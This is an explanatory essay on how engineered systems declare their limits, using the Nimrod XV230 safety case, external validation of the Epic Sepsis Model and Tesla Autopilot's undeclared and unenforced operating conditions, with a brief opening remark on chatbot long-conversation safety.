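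Restarting took a Patriot crew at most 90 seconds, but the same remedy is harder to apply to a chatbot because clearing the context deletes earlier messages, possibly including the only one that showed the user was in danger. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its safe-response performance in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, as the model became better at recognising when something said earlier changed the meaning of a later request. That could be a rise from 40 safe responses in 100 to 60, or from 60 to 90, so a user would also need to know the starting rate and the length of the conversations.

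## The Nimrod safety case: gaps in the analysis that readers were not shown

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province, Afghanistan, and exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, analysts had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet and concluded that the aircraft was safe. They had left a large share of the hazards unresolved, including the one that destroyed XV230, and did not tell their customer how many. The limit that nobody had properly declared was therefore in the safety analysis, rather than in the software as on Ariane 5 and the Patriot.

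### From Piper Alpha to military aircraft

Until 1974, British safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules for particular industries, which the government usually wrote after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set general goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but many high-risk industries adopted them, as nuclear operators already had.

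Safety cases became compulsory for offshore oil after a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made recommendations that led to safety case regulations in 1992. He described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* from the Military Aviation Authority, the UK's military aviation regulator. Cullen also wanted it to be part of a continuing dialogue between the operator and its regulator.

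The Ministry of Defence (MOD) wrote its definition of a safety case into Defence Standard 00-56, and regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft. The manual lists five questions that a safety case must answer:

1. What are we looking at?
2. What could go wrong?
3. How bad could it be?
4. What has anyone done about it, or what could they do?
5. What if it happens?

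The answer to the first question describes the system and its operating context. Airlines fly in a stable, well-understood context, but military aircraft keep being given new tasks. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, but in 2006 the RAF was flying it over landlocked Afghanistan.

### How the fire hazard built up

The Nimrod was a derivative of the De Havilland Comet, and its makers created the fire hazard in three steps over about twenty years:

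- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carries hot air from one engine to start another. SPE, a petroleum engineers' society, explains that it passed close to fuel pipes in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay.
- In about 1979, British Aerospace added a supplementary air-conditioning system that took its air from the same duct. The duct was then hot throughout the flight.
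- In about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling. During refuelling, excess fuel could escape through a blow-off valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals.

The bay had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it in flight. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the duct had certainly ignited the fuel. It found that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling between fuel pipes was the second most likely source.

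If the fuel did overflow, the valve and the duct were both working as designed. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. An analyst who checked how each component might break could have missed the hazard. The hazard came from the positions of two working parts and from a refuelling method that the duct's designers had not needed to consider.

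### The rating of Hazard H73

BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems listed a fire started by the duct as Hazard H73, but left it "open" (work on it was unfinished) and "unclassified" (it had no risk rating). The project team later classified it as "tolerable". According to the trade publication Army Technology, the team leader said in evidence that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

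The safety case also contained factual errors that made the hazard look smaller. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists these among others:

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay has a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| The duct is in use only during engine start | Crews used it routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
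| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak rate was meant to apply to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours a year. That is more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night, and the RAF had a few dozen at most. The crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, could have corrected the statements about the duct and the leaks from memory. But they had no part in the safety case, and very few people at the base knew it existed.

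Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this tend to treat a hazard whose analysis is unfinished as a gap in the paperwork, and to accept the first plausible reason for closing it. A fire suppression system in the bay would have been such a reason, but apparently nobody checked whether there was one.

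The Nimrod's flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked because, like Ariane 4's, it applied only to the conditions in which the aircraft had flown. When BAE Systems handed over its work, the permanent refuelling equipment was about 15 years old, the aircraft were ageing, and the RAF had been using the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. There were also warnings in the form of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004.

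### The handover

According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in the training company Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation of "further work". The Military Aviation Authority puts the unclassified share at "over 30%". A hazard could be both open and unclassified, as H73 was, so somewhere between 40% and 70% of the hazards had at least one of these gaps.

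At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, the company accepted full responsibility and apologised for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures.

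The gaps were in the company's reports, so the customer could have found them without being told. But the project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The complete safety case could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

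The company had therefore recorded the limits of its analysis without declaring them to the people who had to rely on it. A single slide would have been enough:

> This analysis is incomplete. Forty percent of the hazards are open and thirty percent have no risk rating. They include H73, a fire started by the cross-feed duct, which could destroy the aircraft. Nobody who flies or maintains the Nimrod has checked our description of it.

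That would have been awkward to sign off, but it is less certain that it would have saved XV230. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, and at least one precaution was simple. The duct was hot in flight because it supplied the extra air conditioning, so crews could have left that system off. But when the project team eventually dealt with the outstanding hazards, it rated H73 as tolerable on grounds that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate". A team that already believed the aircraft was safe might have done the same even after seeing the slide. The declaration would have been more useful if, for each open hazard, it had listed the facts that nobody had verified and named someone to verify them before sign-off. For H73, a mechanic could have been sent to look for a fire suppression system in the bay.

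### The dispute over safety cases

Haddon-Cave thought the fault went well beyond one contractor and that military safety cases in general had created a culture of "paper safety". In his view, they were too long, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. The consultants who wrote them knew little about the aircraft and set out to argue that it was safe, when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. He had seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long, and he was wary of the notation because its diagrams also start from the conclusion.

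Witnesses had already made several of these complaints to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified there that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that supports the argument and overlook the rest. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

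Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable" in the 2017 speech. The review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short and having the services write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York. They pointed out that systems normally enter service with limitations, so the author should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should indicate where more work is needed. An author who follows this advice has to declare the gaps, because the conclusion includes the remaining work.

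Other defenders, such as Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) in *Assurance 2.0*, want more rigour. They advocate deductive steps, in which the claim must be true if everything offered in support of it is true. In an ordinary safety case, "the bay has a suppression system" might seem adequate support for "a fire in the bay will not destroy the aircraft". A deductive version would also need statements that the system works at altitude, that it reaches the whole bay and that it puts the fire out before the fuel tanks are damaged. Each statement needs evidence, and a missing piece is easier to see. They also want authors to write down the doubts and counter-arguments that could defeat a claim, and to show how they resolved each one. This addresses confirmation bias by requiring authors to look for reasons the claim might be false.

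*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies experience from critical systems such as flight control to the safety frameworks of AI developers. The first of its four key questions is "What is the system?" The Nimrod's analysts answered that question wrongly, describing an aircraft with fire suppression in the bay and a duct that was idle in flight. More rigorous logic would not have corrected that description unless someone had also checked the aircraft.

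The remaining safeguard is challenge from outside. Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil after Piper Alpha, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Wilkinson accepted Leveson's point about confirmation bias and argued that this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator, which needs enough status and pay to attract good people. Wilkinson considered the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model and a poor basis for judging other safety cases.

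That defence is only partly convincing. The Nimrod project also had an outside challenger, QinetiQ, which did not read the reports. An independent reviewer needs the time and the duty to read the whole case, the power to reject it, and access to the evidence. Access can be a problem even for diligent reviewers, such as those who examined a Google DeepMind safety case in 2026. The MOD's problem was that it both created and regulated the risk. According to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), the government's response included setting up a military aviation authority, which is now organisationally separate from the people who prepare the safety cases.

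### Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents

The North Sea record that supporters often cite is a before-and-after comparison of very rare events. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, observes that major accidents there used to recur and have ceased since the safety case regime began. If disasters had struck at random about once every ten years (an invented rate), the chance of a ten-year period with none would be 37% even if nothing had improved. For a period of about 30 years, the chance would be 5%. Over 30 years, an oil industry also changes its equipment, training and workforce, so safety cases could not be credited with all of the improvement.

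Leveson made the opposite claim, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that Leveson gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. Those data start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show what the regime changed. Comparisons between industries would also be hard to interpret, because governments tend to require safety cases where the work is already dangerous. There are more figures for ordinary injuries, but they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

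The most useful evidence is about hazards rather than accidents. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. However, the review dealt with perceived benefits, and companies can believe they have become better at finding hazards without having fewer disasters.

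Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard confirmation bias as a credible objection to safety cases, but point out that most other safety activities also lack evidence that they work, because their effectiveness is very hard to measure. A regulator could at least track what each safety case changes by counting the previously unlisted hazards found, the modifications or operating restrictions that followed, and the hazards still open at sign-off.

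## A hospital sepsis alarm: limits found by outside testing

Some of a system's limits appear in no document, unlike the gaps in the Nimrod safety case, which QinetiQ could have found by reading it. Outsiders can find these limits only by running the system on new data and comparing the results with the maker's, which medical researchers call external validation. A 2021 external validation showed that the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used at hundreds of US hospitals, missed two thirds of sepsis cases at one large medical centre.

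Sepsis is a severe immune response to infection that can cause organs to fail. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise in its early stages.

### What Epic told hospitals

Epic Systems built the sepsis model into its software, which many American hospitals use to keep patient records. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a score from 0 to 100 from the data in a patient's record. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

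Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the 2021 study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic labelled a stay in the training data as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

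Epic's information sheet gave an accuracy range of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale explained below. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said customers could also see the full formula, the inputs, the accuracy measurements and training information. None of this showed a hospital how the model would perform on its own patients, and the Michigan researchers knew of no independent test that might have indicated this.

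### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital was already running the model, so the scores were on file. Using criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the researchers found sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

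Their main measure was discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients who develop sepsis above those who do not. The usual statistic is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Suppose somebody picks one patient with sepsis and one without, both at random:

AUC = P(the patient with sepsis has the higher score)

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. At Michigan the model's AUC was 0.63, so it ranked about 63 pairs in 100 correctly. Epic's figures implied that it would rank at least 76 in 100 correctly.

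The AUC does not tell a nurse how to interpret an alert. Michigan used a threshold of 6, which produced these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 (18% of stays) |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 5% of patients without one. Staff already suspected sepsis in many of the 843 cases the model caught. All but 183 of the 843 patients received timely antibiotics, so the alarm could have improved on ordinary care in at most 7% of all sepsis cases.

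### Epic's reply

Epic objected that Michigan had not tuned the model to its own population and had set a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. The low threshold may partly explain the number of false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and left the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Rescaling the scores to match local sepsis rates would not change that order either.

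The company also said the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two published studies. Singh agreed that the definitions differed and said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

Epic also cited better outcomes, including a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths associated with the system at Prisma Health in South Carolina. Such evidence is hard to interpret. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of death fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They warn that staff who look harder for sepsis also record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

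### Different patients

The Michigan study differed from Epic's in its patients, its definition of sepsis and its treatment of timing. Later research allows each difference to be examined separately, but it does not show exactly how much each contributed to the gap between the two studies' results.

A 2023 study tested the model at nine other hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's results for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at every hospital. Sepsis occurred in 12% of stays at the two hospitals where the model did worst, and in 4% or 5% at the two where it did best. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several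 illnesses at once. If most patients on a ward are already very ill, their records look alike and are harder to rank.

Epic could have warned hospitals about this without knowing those results:

> We measured an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three health systems. The attached table lists the sepsis rate, the share of cancer patients and the AUC for each. If your hospital has a higher sepsis rate or a larger share of cancer patients than any of the three, we have no evidence that the model will work there.

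A cancer centre could have compared its own figures with the table in an afternoon.

### Different definitions of sepsis

Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so researchers identify it from combinations of signs, laboratory results and treatments. To measure how much the choice of definition matters, Dutta and colleagues scored a later version of Epic's model against three definitions, using the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts.

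| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance by the CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

Every row used the same model and patients, but the AUC varied by 0.09. The gap between Michigan's result and the bottom of Epic's range was 0.13, so a change of definition could plausibly account for much of it. A higher AUC also did not mean that alerts were more often correct. At the best-balanced threshold for each definition, about 11% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 and only 7% under SEP-1, which counts fewer than half as many cases.

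A hospital needed to read something like this:

> "Sepsis" here means a stay that the hospital billed as sepsis, and "onset" means the moment a clinician first acted on it. We have not tested the model against clinical criteria. It may not find sepsis that your clinicians would miss.

### Predictions made after treatment began

The original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted the diagnosis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

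In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to test how the model performed without its later predictions. They first removed predictions made after a patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then removed those made after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

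| Predictions counted | AUC | Cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model performed no better than chance. An alert barely changed a patient's estimated probability of sepsis from the 4.9% rate among all patients in the study. In 85% of cases, staff had acted before the patient met the criteria, so only the predictions in the last row could have given them new information.

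Leakage does not explain the whole fall, because records contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's. The difficulty of early prediction may therefore account for more of Epic's drop than its reliance on orders does. Either way, the alarm does not help a hospital before staff suspect sepsis.

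Timing had a larger effect than anything else these studies varied. On one hospital's patients, the same model scored anywhere from 0.87 to 0.47 depending on which predictions the researchers counted. Epic already had the time of clinicians' interventions, since it had used them to define onset, and could have calculated its own version of the last row. With Michigan's figure, the declaration would be:

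> The model uses antibiotic orders as an input. Before anyone has ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, its AUC is 0.47, so it is not reliable for finding patients whom staff do not already suspect of having sepsis.

Few hospitals would have bought an early-warning system with that on the first page.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in the second half of 2022. The new model uses the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quoted the company as saying that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can also retrain the new model on their own records.

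The updated model is clearly better than the original. A 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department found an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested locally trained copies on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUC fell by no more than 0.03 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also found little drop under Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before antibiotic and culture orders, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test.

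This time Epic declared a specific limit. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. A hospital can check that condition against its own records, and the four systems got very different answers:

| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases outside the declared limit | Score needed to catch 60% of the rest | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
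| Michigan | 0.82 | 30% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 15% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 10% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 35 | 20% |

The AUCs leave out the cases in the third column. At Michigan, an alarm set to catch 60% of the remaining cases would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases. The hospital could narrow this gap by drawing blood sooner. It would have no reason to consider doing so if Epic had not disclosed the limit.

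False alarms remain a problem, and researchers disagree about how to count them. Most studies use only each patient's highest score before sepsis began. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that this overstates the model's performance, because clinicians receive alerts one at a time. They tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted by patient, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

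Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and found that doing so for eight hours greatly reduced their number. In Tuttle and colleagues' test, the same rule cut the AUC to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms silenced useful later ones. That result comes from one health system and an untrained copy of the model. Still, a hospital that plans to silence alerts should test the model with silencing on, and the declaration should list the silencing rule among the operating conditions.

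The safest way to do such a test is to run the model silently, recording scores that nobody on the wards can see, as Mass General Brigham did for almost six months. Once clinicians respond to alerts, the extra cultures and antibiotics they order help determine which patients count as having sepsis, which can make the model seem more accurate than it is. A silent trial needs analysts and time, which small hospitals often lack. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

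External validation sometimes supports the maker's own figure. Patel and colleagues pooled the results for several Epic products and got 0.65 for the first sepsis model, but 0.79 for an index that predicts when patients will deteriorate, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. A hospital that had only Epic's figures for the two products could not have known which one to trust.

### Model cards

Epic described the second version in a "model brief" that only customers can open. The best-known template for such documents comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a short public summary for every trained model. The card covers the model's intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, training and test data, accuracy measures and decision thresholds, results broken down by group, and caveats and recommendations.

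A completed card would have helped with the first two causes of Epic's gap. Its author would have had to describe the three health systems under the heading for test data, and a careful author would also have defined sepsis there. The card could still have omitted the third cause, because no heading covers whether the model made its predictions before or after somebody acted on the problem. A card for any alarm should include a line stating this timing.

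Developers also tend to leave the most useful parts of model cards blank. In the largest study of the question, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were completed least often. Developers most consistently filled in the section on training, which describes work they had already done. A limitations section requires new tests, and developers may fear that the results will put users off. That fear may be exaggerated, since downloads rose moderately after the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none.

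### Intended use and the FDA

Nobody had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a card or a test result before hospitals switched on the first sepsis model. The agency's demands depend on a product's intended use, which it infers from the maker's labels, advertising and statements, and from the product's design. (The EU AI Act's "intended purpose" works in a similar way.)

Intended use first determines whether software is a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts clinicians as an example of a device. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance to relax its approach to software that offers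 a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This change probably makes little difference for sepsis alarms, because a clinician responding to an emergency has little time to review a score built from dozens of variables.

If the product is a device, its intended use and risk determine the route to market. Most makers of moderate-risk devices seek 510(k) clearance by showing that the product has the same intended use as a device already on the market and is as safe and effective. A new kind of device needs its own review, and the riskiest devices usually need clinical trials. In May 2026 Bayesian Health announced the first 510(k) clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. Other makers can now compare their products with that one.

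The wording of the intended use also determines which evidence is relevant. Suppose a company applies to sell a model with the results that Kamran and colleagues found. If the intended use is "to help assess patients whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis", the company needs a study of those patients, and antibiotic orders are a legitimate input. If it is "to warn of sepsis before clinicians suspect it", the relevant AUC is 0.47 and the application should fail.

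In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the intended users, the clinical workflow, the test data and the known limitations, and it includes an example model card. Final guidance from August 2025 covers models that change after clearance. A maker can submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, then make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use. The plan can include versions adapted to individual hospitals. For a model like Epic's second version, the plan would have to specify the test that each hospital's copy must pass before it sends its first alert, because a result from Emory is weak evidence of how well the copy in Michigan works.

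## Tesla Autopilot: declared driving conditions that the software did not enforce

Tesla told its customers where Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was unsafe to use, whereas hospitals that bought the first sepsis model did not know its main limits. The owner's manual for one Tesla model had more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features, but the software still engaged on any road where it could detect lane markings.

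The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue orders, looked into four of the crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was active. Three of the four Tesla drivers died. The NTSB reviewed all four crashes in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), its report on a crash in Mountain View, California.

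Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system under SAE International's definitions, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

### The conditions Tesla gave drivers

Before drivers could switch on Autosteer for the first time, they had to accept an on-screen notice that it was designed for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. The notice warned against using it where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The manual also ruled out city streets, construction zones, sharp curves, slippery roads and bad weather. Each time drivers activated Autopilot, a message reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but it did not mention the type of road.

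The NTSB's description of the software shows how little of this Tesla enforced at the time of the Mountain View crash in 2018:

| Condition given to drivers | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Centre divider | Engaged without one, but kept to within 5 mph of the speed limit |
| No cross-traffic, no city streets | Engaged regardless of the type of road |
| Clear lane markings | Engaged wherever it detected markings, including worn ones |
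| Good visibility | Became unavailable if the camera or sensors gave too little data |
| Hands on the wheel at all times | Allowed up to 3 minutes without hands before the first alert on some highways |

The top row matters most for the later argument. The software could already distinguish divided roads from undivided ones, so Tesla could have made it refuse to engage on undivided roads. Instead, Tesla had it apply a lower speed limit there.

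### Which crashes were outside the domain

The NTSB judged that two of the four crashes happened in conditions "clearly outside" Autopilot's operational design domain (ODD):

| Crash | What happened | Relation to the declared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | The car drove under a truck turning across the highway; the driver died | Outside: cross-traffic |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | The car hit a fire truck parked across a freeway lane; nobody reported an injury | Suitable road, but a hazard that the manual warned about |
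| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | The car steered out of its lane and hit a barrier; the driver died | Suitable type of road, with some faded markings |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | The car drove under a truck pulling out of a driveway; the driver died | Outside: cross-traffic |

Neither Florida highway was a limited-access road, where traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. Near the Delray Beach crash, more than 34 side roads and driveways met the highway within five miles. At 68 mph, the Tesla would have passed one about every eight seconds. The two truck drivers had failed to give way, but drivers on such roads have to expect this to happen eventually.

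The Culver City car was on an interstate, where Tesla intended people to use Autopilot. The vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid the fire truck, and the Tesla accelerated into the truck. The Model X manual warned of almost exactly this sequence, in which the car ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary vehicle. The crash therefore involved a limit on what the system could do inside its operational design domain (ODD).

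The Mountain View crash is harder to classify. The car was approaching an exit, where a widening triangle of pavement separates the exit lane from the freeway. One of the lines along this triangle had faded over roughly the first 315 feet, which the car covered in under three and a half seconds. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost the lane or followed a stronger line on the far side of the triangle. If "clear lane markings" means clear at every point, the car left its domain for a few seconds on an otherwise suitable freeway, and few drivers would think to switch Autopilot off for that.

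Tesla's declared domain was also too broad in places, so a driver who stayed within it would still have met conditions that Level 2 systems handled badly. The NTSB cites tests by the American Automobile Association in which Level 2 systems from four makers did best on open freeways and struggled in moderate traffic and where lanes divide or merge. Most could not stay in their lane on curved stretches of freeway.

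### Tesla's case for leaving the choice to drivers

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards limiting their systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five described what they were doing in response. Tesla did not formally respond, but it told investigators that ODD limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where to use them. It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive.

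This argument has some merit. A driver can see a cyclist, a roadworks sign or a bank of fog that isn't on any map. An attentive driver on a quiet rural road may be no worse off with Autosteer on, and a lock based on road type would take the feature away from people who use it carefully. Handing the steering back to the driver whenever the car leaves a permitted road also carries a risk.

But Tesla's answer to investigators contradicted its manual, which said that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". A hazard analyst who relied on the manual could have left out farm driveways, but would have had to consider every road in the country with painted lines if they relied on Tesla's answer. SAE's standard also treats the ODD of a Level 2 system as limited, and Tesla itself capped Autopilot's speed at 90 mph rather than letting the driver decide.

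### How well people supervise automation

Tesla's position depends on drivers staying attentive, but the research the NTSB reviewed suggests that they often lose attention. People are poor at monitoring automation that seldom requires them to act, and they become complacent when it has worked reliably for a long time. A 2018 on-road study found that drivers using automation often disengaged from the driving task, sometimes for prolonged periods.

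The Mountain View driver is an especially clear example, because he already knew about the fault and would have learned nothing more about it from a warning in a manual. His family and a friend said that Autopilot had steered him towards the same triangle of pavement several times. Data from the car showed two similar incidents, on 27 February and 19 March, in which he corrected the steering within two seconds. After the second, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost driven him into the median again. Four days later, Autopilot drove him into the median while a game was open on his phone, and he neither braked nor steered.

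Autopilot checked for attention by measuring the slight turning force that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. This is a poor measure, since people can hold a wheel while looking at a phone. On the day of the crash, it was also far too slow:

- The first alert could come as late as 3 minutes after the driver let go. At 65 mph, a car travels more than three miles in that time.
- The car turned towards the barrier 5.9 seconds before impact.
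- In the last minute, the system detected no force on the wheel 43% of the time, and it gave no alert.

In June 2018 Tesla shortened the delay to between 10 and 60 seconds, depending on speed, and added an immediate alert for some cases where the system loses the lane. At 90 mph, a car still travels a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had found that most crashes give a driver less than 3 seconds to react. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe complied, so the longer American delay was not technically necessary.

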